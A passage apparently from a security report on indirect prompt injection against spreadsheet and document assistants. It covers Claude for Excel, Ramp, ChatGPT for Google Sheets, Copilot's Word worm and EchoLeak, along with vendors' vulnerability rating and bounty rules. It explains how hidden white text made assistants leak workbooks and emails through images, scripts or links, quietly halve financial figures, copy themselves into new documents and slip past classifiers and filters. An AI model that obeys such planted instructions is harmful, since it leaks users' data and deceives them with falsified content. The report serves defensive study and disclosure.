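PromptArmor emailed Ramp's security address on 19 February 2026 and wrote again on 27 February and 13 March. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March and explained that the report had arrived while the company was moving between disclosure programmes. On 16 March, Ramp said it had resolved the issue around noon that day, 25 days after the first email and two days after confirming receipt.

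PromptArmor calls the behaviour a vulnerability, while Ramp's quoted reply refers to an "issue". Neither explains what Ramp changed, so outsiders can't tell whether Ramp removed the attack route or only added an approval prompt. PromptArmor relies on Ramp's statement that the problem is gone.

### ChatGPT for Google Sheets

OpenAI's add-on for Google Sheets had more than 185,000 downloads within a month of its launch, according to PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user working on an internal financial model imported an outside dataset that contained an instruction in white text. She then asked ChatGPT to help integrate the data into her model.

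Besides editing cells, ChatGPT could run scripts using the permissions the user had given the add-on. These permissions covered other workbooks in her Google account. The hidden instruction made ChatGPT run a script that the attacker controlled.

The user had turned off the add-on's "Apply edits automatically" setting, so she could reasonably expect ChatGPT to ask before it acted, but the script ran without an approval prompt. PromptArmor doesn't explain why. The setting may have applied only to the add-on's ordinary edits and not to scripts, even though scripts can also make edits.

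The script first copied the financial model to the attacker's server. The model contained a link to a budget workbook, so the script opened that workbook and copied it too. It kept following links until it had copied 12 workbooks. That number depends on how the files in the demonstration account were linked, and an attack on another user might copy one workbook or several dozen.

Here the model only had to start a script that did the rest, whereas in the Claude demonstration the model had to compose every piece of text that left the workbook. According to PromptArmor, clicking the stop button in the sidebar did not stop a script that was already running.

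The same kind of script could cover the ChatGPT sidebar with an imitation that the attacker controls. The imitation could edit the sheet as ChatGPT does, record the user's requests and ask her to log in to OpenAI or reconnect other services. A script could also open a pop-up asking for her password. If the attacker controls the panel where the user expects approval prompts, the user can no longer trust a prompt that appears there.

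PromptArmor reported the attack by email on 8 May 2026. OpenAI's automated reply was about the reporting channel, and PromptArmor confirmed that it preferred email. PromptArmor wrote again on 12 and 18 May, received no further reply and published on 27 May. It said that OpenAI's documentation discussed the add-on's functional limits and data handling but didn't mention its ability to run privileged scripts or the risk of indirect injection. It published so that customers could take both into account.

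At that point, OpenAI had neither accepted the report as a vulnerability nor called the behaviour intended. Nineteen days is a short wait, since researchers commonly give vendors 45 or 90 days. Ramp had also sent no reply 19 days after PromptArmor's report, but it resolved the issue six days later. OpenAI's silence reflects poorly on its handling of reports, but it doesn't show how the company would have classified this one. The published evidence here comes from PromptArmor alone, whereas in the Claude case the vendor's changes support PromptArmor's account.

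### A diagram in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Security researcher Adam Logue found an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used an Excel file to steal the user's emails. According to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, the attack starts when the user asks Copilot to summarise the spreadsheet. Instructions in white text across several sheets then gradually replace that task with the attacker's.

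Copilot could search the user's recent emails and other data belonging to her organisation. It could also draw diagrams with Mermaid, a text format that software turns into charts, and the diagrams could contain working links. Logue combined these abilities to make Copilot fetch the emails, encode them as a string of digits and letters, and put the string in a link behind a fake login button.

daily.dev's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Arbitrary Data Exfiltration via Mermaid Diagrams*, which summarises Logue's own post, reports that the data left when the user clicked the button. Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025) describes a single initial click with no further interaction, which makes the attack sound more automatic than it was. A user who wondered why a spreadsheet summary required a login could have stopped the attack by not clicking. Inspecting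 the link first would have helped less, because the encoding made the emails unreadable.

Logue reported the attack on 15 August 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 8 September and had fixed it by 26 September, Cyber Security News reports. He received no bounty because Microsoft's programme did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot at the time, although Microsoft has since listed the product as eligible.

Microsoft's fix stopped users from interacting with such content in Copilot's diagrams, which closed the route Logue had used. The published accounts don't describe any change that would make the model less likely to follow instructions hidden in a spreadsheet, so an attacker who wanted the emails could look for another way to extract them.

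Researchers at Cato AI Labs later described three other ways for a malicious email to make Copilot leak data, in a report of 3 December 2026 covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In one, Copilot generated an Excel file or other document containing an outside address with private data in it. Microsoft's background software then opened the address, so the data left without anyone opening the file.

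Unlike Logue's attack, which delivered its instructions through a workbook, that attack used the workbook to send data out. Checking incoming spreadsheets for hidden text would therefore not have prevented it. Microsoft assigned the problem a CVE and, according to Cato's timeline, patched it on 11 November. Cato did not know of any affected customers.

### The Excel flaw CVE-2026-26144

Microsoft (2026) published an advisory on 10 March for CVE-2026-26144, a flaw in Excel that an attacker could use to make Copilot's Agent mode send data out. The advisory doesn't describe what the user did or exactly which data could leave. Microsoft calls the attack "zero-click", meaning the user would not have to do anything to trigger it.

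The advisory gives the cause as *cross-site scripting*, an old type of flaw in which a program puts outside data into a web page without neutralising any code the data contains. The code then runs as though it belonged to the page. Parts of many office programs work like web pages, so the flaw can also occur outside a browser. The usual fix, as with SQL injection, is to make the program treat outside data only as data.

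Some press coverage, such as TechRadar's *This 'fascinating' Microsoft Excel security flaw teams up spreadsheets and Copilot Agent*, presents the attack as a combination of cross-site scripting and indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's advisory doesn't mention prompt injection. Its description is consistent with an attack in which text in a workbook manipulated the model and the scripting flaw let the data out, but also with one in which code operated Copilot directly, without manipulating the model.

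Prompt injection may therefore have played a part, but there is no good public evidence that it caused the flaw. The person who reported it is anonymous, and the advisory contains no demonstration that outsiders could examine. For now, the case should count as an ordinary software defect that an AI assistant made more harmful. It does not prove that Microsoft accepts prompt injection in Excel as a vulnerability.

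Zero Day Initiative's *The March 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) supports this reading. It calls the flaw a "simple" scripting bug that an attacker could use to make Copilot leak data. The review notes that flaws that only disclose information rarely receive Microsoft's highest severity rating, Critical, but agrees with that rating here. It assumes that the attacker would get only data the logged-on user could access.

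That could still be far more data than the open workbook contains. In June 2026, Microsoft said that Copilot's Excel Agent could now search a company's files, emails, meetings, chats and transcripts, and that this was on by default. Microsoft was still completing the rollout that month.

In the CVE record, Microsoft scores the flaw 7.5 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and no user action required. The US National Vulnerability Database scores it 4.7, with a low impact on confidentiality and some user action required. The lower score would fit a scripting flaw in which Copilot played little part, though the record contains no explanation for the difference. Both scores rate the impact on integrity as zero, so neither accounts for the possibility of altered figures.

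Microsoft released a fix with the advisory and asked customers to install it. The company considered exploitation unlikely and had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

### What the approval prompts missed

The five cases differ most in what the user had a chance to refuse.

| Case | User's chance to refuse | How data left | What left | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Excel | Approval prompt that hid the formula | Image formula | Summary of a financial model | New warning and default model within six days |
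| Ramp Sheets AI | None | Image formula | Financial figures | Said it had resolved the issue after 25 days |
| ChatGPT for Google Sheets | None, although automatic edits were off | Script | 12 workbooks | Only an automated reply before publication 19 days later |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (Logue) | Could decline to click a fake login button | Link in a diagram | Recent emails | Fixed within 42 days, no bounty |
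| CVE-2026-26144 | None, according to Microsoft | Network request through Copilot | Not specified | CVE, Critical rating and a patch |

PromptArmor also includes Google in what it calls a consistent pattern across vendors and lists Gemini in Sheets among the assistants on the market, but its overview doesn't describe an attack on Gemini. Gemini in Sheets is worth testing because it reads cells that other people may have filled in. The results for ChatGPT in Google Sheets don't show whether Gemini is vulnerable, because they depended on the ChatGPT add-on's scripts and permissions.

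Adding more approval prompts would have helped in the Ramp case but not in the Claude case, which already had one. The timing of a prompt also matters. PromptArmor describes an add-on, GPT for Excel and Sheets, that asks for approval once per session and then allows further edits. A user who approves a harmless change and then imports a stranger's table in the same session would have no say over the edits the table causes.

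A user can judge a formula that contacts the internet only if she knows where the request will go and which data it will contain. The full formula shows her the address, but the data may be hard to recognise. Logue's attack encoded the emails, and a formula can refer to other cells without showing their contents. A better prompt would decode the request and show her a plain description, such as "Excel is about to send next year's revenue forecast to an unfamiliar website." Ordinary software could work out much of this from the formula, without relying on the assistant's description of the edit.

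Organisations can also make this decision for their users. PromptArmor recommends that administrators restrict Excel features that contact outside services, and that companies keep untrusted content out of workbooks with sensitive data. Restricting the features is more practical, because most financial models do not need images from the internet, whereas the purpose of the user's workbook was to compare private figures with outside ones.

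Even a perfect warning about network requests would not reveal altered figures. Suppose an imported table makes the assistant change a growth assumption from 4 to 6 per cent in a model that starts with annual revenue of €10 million. The forecast for the fifth year rises from about €12.2 million to €13.4 million. No data leaves the workbook. The approval prompt can show the entire edit, the number 6, but users can't tell that it's wrong unless they know what the number should have been.

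## Case reports from Word files, PDFs and retrieved documents

Altering a growth assumption can harm a company even if no data leaves the workbook. In *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy demonstrated this kind of attack on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. He showed that text hidden in one Word document could make Copilot falsify a second document and copy the hidden text into it. Anyone who then used the second document as source material exposed a third to the same attack.

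### From one document to the next

In Måløy's example, an employee drafts a financial report with Copilot, using a market analysis as source material. She downloaded the analysis from a website she trusts, but an attacker has compromised the site, and the file contains instructions hidden in white text. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* reports that Copilot for Word strips the formatting before it passes text to the model, so the model can read the hidden instructions.

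The hidden text in the demonstration contained two instructions. The first was to halve every financial figure in a quarterly report. The second, presented as routine record-keeping, was to copy the hidden text into the new document and conceal it there. Copilot followed both without telling the user.

The employee then shares what looks like a legitimate report. When a colleague uses it as a source for his own report, the instructions take effect again, and his report then contains them too. They can keep spreading this way without the original file or the compromised website.

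The errors can also build up. Suppose the correct revenue is €8 million. The first report gives €4 million, and a second report that takes its revenue from the first may give €2 million. Halving demonstrates the effect clearly, but anyone who knows the business would probably notice it. A 2 per cent cut in each report would be much harder to spot, and after five reports the figure would still be about 90 per cent of the correct one.

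The user doesn't have to attach the malicious file. In a mode called Work IQ, Copilot searches her OneDrive, Microsoft's online file store, and TechRadar reports that it can find the file there on its own. Chang and colleagues found that an injected instruction alone rarely matches an ordinary question. This isn't a problem when the instruction is hidden in a real report on a subject the company writes about. But a system that retrieves only the best-matching passages might leave out the hidden text.

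Måløy calls the attack a worm, meaning malicious software that spreads by copying itself. Researchers had already built one, Morris II, that targeted AI email assistants. Måløy believes his is among the first public demonstrations of a worm that spreads through documents in a mainstream office suite. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, says the copying is new to him, though he had seen plenty of white text before.

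How far such a worm would spread depends on how often people reuse documents and how often the copying works. If people use each carrier as a source for *r* new documents on average, and the copying works with probability *p*, each carrier produces

R = r × p

new carriers. With three reuses and a 50 per cent success rate, R is 1.5 and the number of carriers tends to grow. With a 20 per cent success rate, R is 0.6, and an outbreak would reach only 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 documents on average, including the first. Real values would vary between companies and models. But the formula shows that a vendor could stop the worm from spreading widely without stopping every individual attack.

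### Two mitigations

Måløy sent Microsoft his reproduction steps, videos and exact prompts. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles vulnerability reports, and the product teams then worked with him for 144 days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack |
| 9 March | Microsoft opens a case |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour and starts work on mitigations |
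| 3 April | Microsoft releases the first mitigation, a new editing feature called Edit with Copilot |
| 9 April | Måløy finds that his original wording no longer works, but reproduces the attack with a new task |
| 10 April | Microsoft opens a second case |
| 8 June | Publication moves to 15 July at Microsoft's request |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduces the attack, including the copying, on GPT-5.6 |
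| 28 July | Måløy publishes, with the attack still working |

The first mitigation stopped the prompt that Måløy had reported, but his replacement prompt, which manipulated financial figures, worked within six days of the release. An attacker can use any wording that produces a false report, so blocking one version gives customers little protection.

A newer model may follow injected instructions less often, but Måløy's result on 15 July is hard to attribute to a slow upgrade because the test used a newer model than the one in Microsoft's upgrade. Some injections still succeeded against the GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's tests, and an attacker with a Copilot subscription can keep trying injections until one works.

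Måløy first set a 90-day deadline for publication, and he extended it twice. He described how the attack works but withheld the wording, so other researchers can't repeat his exact test. Still, Microsoft's confirmation in March is good evidence that the behaviour was real. He argues that organisations can't reduce their exposure to a risk they don't know about, and that silence would not have protected them.

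Microsoft's public statement, quoted by TechRadar, begins, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher." Måløy reports that the attack still worked with all current mitigations in place. Both can be true if Microsoft meant the particular prompts he had sent, but a customer could easily take the sentence to mean that the problem was fixed. Microsoft also says that it has safeguards at several points against "this class of risk" and is still strengthening them, but it gives no date for a complete fix.

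At the end of July, press reports still described the attack as working, including Constantin's (2026) *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* gives a CVE for another of Måløy's findings but not for this one.

### Why the usual precautions fail

Microsoft and Måløy both advise customers to be careful with outside documents and to review what Copilot produces. Care with outside documents can stop a worm from entering a company, but it is less useful afterwards, because the next infected document arrives from inside the company under a colleague's name. Reviewing Copilot's output helps only if the reviewer knows what the figures should be. Microsoft's Document Inspector can't detect white text, so it would miss an infected document like the one in the demonstration.

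Måløy suggests that generated documents carry a record of their source material and the model's edits. Investigators could use it to trace an injection back to the file that started it, though it wouldn't prevent the injection. The record could be more useful if assistants also read it. If Word saved source tags like CaMeL's in the finished file, Copilot could still treat the second report as partly outside text, even though an employee had written it.

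He also says a filter is not an easy solution, because a model has to read a passage to judge whether it is an attack, and by then the passage may already have affected its judgement. In his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." A separate model used for the check has the same problem, since it also has to read the passage, and iTnews adds that it would need to be about as capable as the model it protects.

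This is a strong argument against expecting a filter to catch every injection, but simpler protections could still work against this attack. Word files record the colour and size of their text. Ordinary software could check these before Copilot strips the formatting, and remove white text on a white background without judging its meaning. An attacker could respond by hiding the text in another way, or by placing it visibly on page 60 of a long appendix. But the attacker would lose the easiest method, and a visible paragraph that copied itself into every report would attract attention.

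### Tampering as a vulnerability

The Word case helps show how vendors classify reports because its main harm was to integrity. The demonstration altered content but sent no data to the attacker. Microsoft still opened two cases, confirmed the behaviour and released two mitigations, so it clearly considered altered content worth engineering work. But opening a case commits a vendor only to investigating, and a vendor can improve a product without accepting that it had a vulnerability.

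Microsoft's response to an earlier report from Måløy gives firmer evidence. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* appeared on 14 July 2026 and credits him. According to iTnews, it covers three ways in which hidden instructions in an outside email could manipulate Copilot in Outlook. They could

- shift the times of appointments in a daily summary;
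- insert internal material into a reply to the attacker;
- make Copilot report, falsely, that the organisation was under cyberattack.

The first and third of these alter what the user reads, and the second leaks data. Microsoft gave the whole group a CVE, classed the weakness as command injection and listed its impact as "Tampering". Microsoft therefore accepts at least some indirect prompt injection as a vulnerability, including cases that produce false answers.

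The severity score puts much less weight on the false answers than the title suggests. Microsoft rated the impact on confidentiality as high and the impact on integrity as low, for a score of 6.3 out of 10. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which combines the three kinds of damage as

1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

where C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A high rating counts as 0.56, a low one as 0.22 and none as 0. For the Outlook flaw, this gives 1 − 0.44 × 0.78, or about 0.66. The rest of the formula takes account of how easy the attack is.

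With the same ease of attack, the low integrity rating alone would produce a score of 3.5, and the leak alone would produce 5.7. The formula treats confidentiality and integrity identically, so an attack with a high integrity rating and no leak would also score 5.7. A rater could reasonably give a high integrity rating to an attack that halves the revenue in a company's financial report. When altered content gets a low score, it is because of how the rater judged the damage.

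Microsoft's fix for Outlook requires customers to turn on a feature that tags email from outside senders. Microsoft's mitigations can then isolate that text before Copilot receives it. This works for email because the mail system records where a message came from. It would not help much against the Word worm after the first step, because the hidden text is then in a file that an employee created.

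### EchoLeak and the retrieved email

EchoLeak, an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used retrieved text to steal data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Security's research group carried it out. Aim sold protection for AI systems, so it had a commercial interest in the finding, but Microsoft confirmed and fixed the flaw.

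The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about her work, Copilot would search her mailbox, files and chats for relevant text. The email covered a range of common office topics, so it was likely to match many different questions. Once Copilot retrieved it, the email was in the same context as the company's private material.

The email's instructions made Copilot choose the most sensitive information in its context and put it in an image URL. The attack bypassed the three protections Microsoft had in place.

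1. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions. The email read like ordinary guidance for staff, and the classifier did not flag it.
2. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. Copilot wrote the address in a form that the filter did not recognise.
3. The browser could load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would itself fetch an outside address, so the request reached the attacker's server through Microsoft.

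The attacker could also get Copilot to leave the email out of the sources it cited. The user would then have had little reason to connect a missing image with a message from a stranger.

Aim called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the user didn't have to open the email or follow a link, but she did have to ask a question that made Copilot retrieve the email. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, which makes the attack sound more automatic than Ravia's account does. The attack could take only what was in the context at the time, such as the conversation so far and the files Copilot had fetched, so a question about holiday leave would probably have exposed much less than one about a planned acquisition.

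Ravia proposes the name "LLM scope violation" for attacks in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged one to open files for it, which is the confused deputy problem again. His definition concerns what the attacker can read through the model, whereas in the Word case the attacker uses the model to write. An outsider who can change a company's financial report has also gained a power the company never gave him, so there is no obvious reason to count only data leaks as breaches.

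### The advisory and the fix

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further security problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the completed fix to May. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June. Gruss considered five months a very long time for such a flaw, and thought it took that long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them.

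exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's advisory, which describes the flaw as "fully mitigated" and requires nothing of customers. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could change it for everyone at once. The advisory explains that the CVE exists to provide transparency. Without it, customers might never have learned from Microsoft that their data had been at risk.

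Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw differently. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists both scores.

| | Microsoft | National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on confidentiality | High | High |
| Impact on integrity | Low | None |
| Damage beyond the flawed component | Yes | No |
| Score | 9.3, Critical | 7.5, High |

The third row shows what CVSS calls "scope", which a rater marks as changed when a flaw in one component harms something under a different security authority. This change alone would raise the database's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the low integrity rating accounts for the rest of the difference. Microsoft therefore scored EchoLeak as a flaw that crossed a boundary between components, while the database scored it as a serious leak within one component. Microsoft rated the flaw in its own product as more severe than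 the database did, which is relevant to the reports it has refused.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used for "concrete data exfiltration" from an AI product in real use. That fairly describes what Aim demonstrated, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers.

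### What carries over to documents

The EchoLeak demonstration used an email, but most of it would work the same way with a file, because Copilot also searches OneDrive, Office files and SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared company sites. Reddy and Gujral describe an attacker who can send the victim's organisation either emails or documents. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a later Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-24299, and includes shared documents among the untrusted text that enters Copilot's context. The steps after retrieval, from the choice of data to the image request, don't depend on the kind of file that carried the instructions.

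Anyone can send an email to a published address, but a document has to reach a place that the user's assistant searches. In Måløy's example, the employee downloads the file herself. A contractor could also share a folder, or someone could save an attachment to the team's files. Once there, a document may stay for years and be retrieved for questions from everyone with access to it. It may also no longer show that it came from outside, which an email's sender address normally does.

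ChatGPT users face similar attacks when they connect the chatbot to their own accounts. AgentFlayer, a 2025 demonstration by the security company Zenity, is the attack on secret keys that Schneier describes. The instructions were in a shared document, but they could also have been in a PDF. As with EchoLeak, an image request sent the stolen data to the attacker.

ShadowLeak was an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The user had connected the agent to Gmail, and a crafted email contained visually hidden instructions to find sensitive messages and visit an outside address with the data included in it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the attack succeeded in all of the researchers' repeated controlled tests. Blocking images would not have stopped it. The agent made the request from its provider's servers, so a company that monitors its employees' browsers and computers might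 find no trace of the leak.

### Routes, features and the wider weakness

The fixes for these attacks on Microsoft's assistants differ in how much they cover. The table includes another of Måløy's findings, which he disclosed in June 2026. iTnews reports that a malicious web page could use the "Summarise with Copilot" function to save an unwanted memory, which persisted across sessions until someone deleted it.

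| Case | Main effect | What Microsoft changed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Stolen data | Removal of certain links and images from incoming outside content, according to Reddy and Gujral | One route out |
| Copilot memory | Unwanted saved memory | A fix for all customers | One feature |
| Outlook | Altered answers and leaked material | Isolation of email that carries an outside-sender tag | One feature, if the customer turns on tagging |
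| Word, April | Altered document and copied instructions | New editing feature | The reported wording |
| Word, July | Altered figures and copied instructions | Newer model | At best, a lower chance of success |

None of these changes removes the underlying weakness, which Gruss describes as using trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He expects a lasting solution to require either models that separate the two much better or mandatory controls in the software around the models. Reddy and Gujral mention reports of a broader change after EchoLeak, an option to restrict Copilot's outside communications in certain contexts. This could cover several routes at once, but Copilot would lose some useful functions.

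Microsoft has fixed individual leaks in Copilot, but others have followed. Adam Logue reported his attack, which used a spreadsheet and a diagram, in August 2025, about three months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, and CVE-2026-24299 came later. Embrace The Red explains this pattern with Willison's term "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Injected text can leak data only if the assistant has all three. Copilot has the first two by default because users want it to read their own files and other people's, so vendors concentrate on restricting the third.

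That strategy has no direct equivalent for the Word attack, because the false figures reach the reader in the document that the user asked Copilot to write. Microsoft can't block that route without defeating the product's purpose.

The copying is easier to stop than the altered figures. Before saving a draft, ordinary software could check whether Copilot had added text that a reader can't see, and remove it or ask the user. The hidden form of the worm would then fail at the first new document, whatever wording the attacker used. To catch altered figures, software would have to compare each number in the draft with the user's sources. It could flag €4 million where the accounts have €8 million, but it would also flag many legitimate changes, such as currency conversions, forecasts and half-year figures.

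## Vendors' written rules on what counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft worked on the Word worm for months and released two mitigations, but no CVE for it is known. Vendors decide separately whether to fix a problem, whether to give it a CVE, how to rate its severity and whether to pay the person who reported it. They publish rules for some of these decisions, but AI flaws don't fit the rules well. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that such flaws often exploit the probabilistic behaviour of AI systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair.

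### Microsoft's severity ratings

In August 2023, Microsoft (2023) added AI flaws to its "bug bar", the tables its security staff use to rate reports. It wanted to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework for discussing a flaw's impact. The first version had three categories of AI flaw. The undated version online in June 2026 has two, plus a separate list of content problems.

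Hidden instructions in a file fall under *inference manipulation*, which means changing a model's response to a request without changing the model itself. Microsoft defines prompt injection as the ability to inject instructions that cause unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". The rating depends on that impact and on what the user has to do for the attack to work.

| What the attacker can do | User interaction | Severity |
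|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | None | Critical |
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | One or more clicks | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the output | Not specified | Blank |

Microsoft uses the ratings Moderate and Low elsewhere on the same page, so it could have given manipulated output a low rating instead of leaving the rating blank. The blank probably means that Microsoft doesn't consider a wrong answer alone a security vulnerability, but Microsoft doesn't state this. Its CVE for Copilot in Outlook covers both false answers and a leak, so it doesn't show that Microsoft would have issued a CVE for the false answers alone.

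It is also unclear what counts as user interaction. EchoLeak worked only after an employee had asked Copilot a question, and Microsoft still rated it Critical, so an ordinary question to the assistant doesn't seem to lower the rating. Adam Logue's attack needed a click on a fake login button, which fits a rating of Important. Opening a supplier's workbook might or might not count as user interaction.

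Adding an approval prompt could lower a leak's rating from Critical to Important, because the user normally has to click to approve. This could happen even if the prompt hides the part of the action that matters, as Claude's did in PromptArmor's demonstration. Microsoft treats the table as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so its analysts could adjust the rating to account for this.

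Microsoft doesn't define "privileged actions" either, and the Word worm shows why a definition would help. In that attack, an outsider with no right to edit an employee's report got Copilot to put false figures into it. If a privileged action is anything the attacker couldn't have done himself, the attack should be rated at least Important. If the term covers only special powers, such as running code or deleting files, then Copilot only produced manipulated output, which has no rating. The broader reading makes more sense for a confused deputy attack, because the attacker borrows the user's authority whether Copilot changes a report or runs code.

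The bug bar has a separate entry for altering valid input so that a model gives an incorrect output. Microsoft's example is an altered image that the model misclassifies, but supplier A's hidden credit of €4,000 is arguably similar. The entry lists the same effects and ratings as the one for prompt injection, so it makes little difference to Microsoft's rating whether the hidden row contains a command or a false figure. If the only result is a wrong recommendation, Microsoft leaves the severity blank in both cases.

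A wrong recommendation might instead be a content problem. Microsoft marks these as in or out of scope for investigation but doesn't rate their severity. The closest category is "Information Integrity", for false or misleading content created "with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". Supplier A intends to deceive, but it is deceiving one buyer in private rather than the public. Microsoft reserves the right to classify anything the page doesn't cover as it sees fit.

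Microsoft deals with by-design behaviour more directly in its rules for Windows. If an attacker can combine a vulnerability with by-design behaviour to do something more serious, Microsoft gives the vulnerability the higher severity rating. Those rules don't govern Copilot, but the same reasoning would help classify a spreadsheet formula that contacts an outside address, since the formula works as intended and the damage comes from how the attacker uses it.

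However, the Windows rule applies only if there is a vulnerability. A vendor who considers it normal for a model to follow text in a file could argue that there is none, only two features working as designed. Microsoft's AI rules make this argument harder, because they define the vulnerability as the injection together with its security impact.

### What Microsoft pays for

Microsoft named Excel and Word in a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot that ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026. Only participants in Microsoft's Zero Day Quest hacking event could earn awards, and only for flaws rated Critical or Important. Ordinary software flaws, which Microsoft rates under a separate table for online services, could also qualify.

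Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 7 April 2026, covers the consumer version of Copilot in browsers, Windows and mobile and messaging apps. It has no closing date, and since February 2025 it has also covered flaws rated Moderate. Its list of products doesn't include Excel or Word. A researcher who attacks Copilot through a workbook in October 2026 therefore doesn't clearly qualify under either programme, although Microsoft may still pay under its Standard Award Policy.

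The amount also depends on how Microsoft categorises the flaw. These were the maximum awards in the Microsoft 365 Copilot programme for a high-quality report:

| Category | Critical | Important |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| SQL or command injection | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Information disclosure | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 |

A leak caused by hidden text could fit several of these categories. Microsoft classed the Outlook flaw as command injection. A Critical report in that category would have earned up to $20,000, compared with $8,000 for inference manipulation. A report that qualifies for several awards gets the highest one, so a researcher has good reason to describe every category that fits.

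Both programmes exclude prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker. This rule excludes most jailbreaks but does not exclude the supplier's attack on the buyer. But Microsoft asks researchers to use test accounts, so the same person usually plays both supplier and buyer. A report is much stronger if it uses two accounts and shows that the supplier's account can't open the files the attack reaches.

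Microsoft also excludes attacks that need "extensive or unlikely user actions". Opening a price quote and asking which supplier is cheaper is neither extensive nor unlikely. The exclusion would more reasonably apply to an attack that requires the user to dismiss several clear warnings.

Under the consumer programme, researchers should report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. This rule is hard to apply to indirect injection. In the Word case, an OpenAI model followed the hidden text, but Microsoft chose to strip the formatting and let Copilot write the result into a document, so each company could point to the other's part in the failure. An outside researcher can't easily tell which company is responsible, and would be wise to report to both.

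### Attacks that work only some of the time

Microsoft pays only for flaws that can be reproduced on the latest, fully patched version of the product. Traditional software flaws often work every time under the right conditions, but a prompt injection may work once in five attempts. Neither of Microsoft's Copilot bounty programmes specifies a minimum success rate.

Suppose an attack succeeds one time in five, and an analyst at the vendor tries it three times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. With ten attempts, the chance that all fail drops to about 11 per cent. An analyst who stops after three could easily reject an attack that would succeed against a fifth of the people who open the file.

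Microsoft asks for the ID of the conversation in which the attack worked, which presumably lets its staff examine the original session instead of relying only on attempts to reproduce the attack. Researchers can also help by reporting how many times they tried the attack and how many times it worked. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* quotes Microsoft's warning that subtle changes in phrasing can manipulate an AI system and leave little or no obvious trace.

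The requirement to use the latest version is also a problem because vendors can change a hosted model at any time. An attack that exploits a real flaw may stop working before anyone tests the report, then work again with slightly different wording.

### Google's rules

Google (2023) published criteria for AI reports in October 2023, under its existing bounty programmes. It accepted prompt injections that victims can't see and that change the state of their accounts or assets. It also accepted injections into tools whose responses are used "to make decisions that directly affect victim users". A hidden sentence that makes an assistant recommend the wrong supplier fits that second description quite well.

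The same criteria excluded misleading or factually incorrect content that someone generates in "your own session", with jailbreaks as an example. Google evidently had in mind a user who makes a chatbot produce something false and then reports it. The exclusion fits the supplier's attack much less well, because the buyer's wrong recommendation appears in her own session but the supplier caused it.

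Google replaced these rules in October 2025 with a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* reports that qualifying flaws include prompt injections that the victim can't see and that change the state of the victim's account. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope. That description is too broad, because the article's own list of accepted effects includes changes to a victim's data and leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval, and injection can cause both.

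The two accounts agree if vendors classify an injection by its effect. An injection that changes an account or leaks data would be in scope, and one that only changes what the assistant writes would be a content problem. heise gives the example of a manipulated calendar entry that opens a victim's smart shutters and switches the lights on or off.

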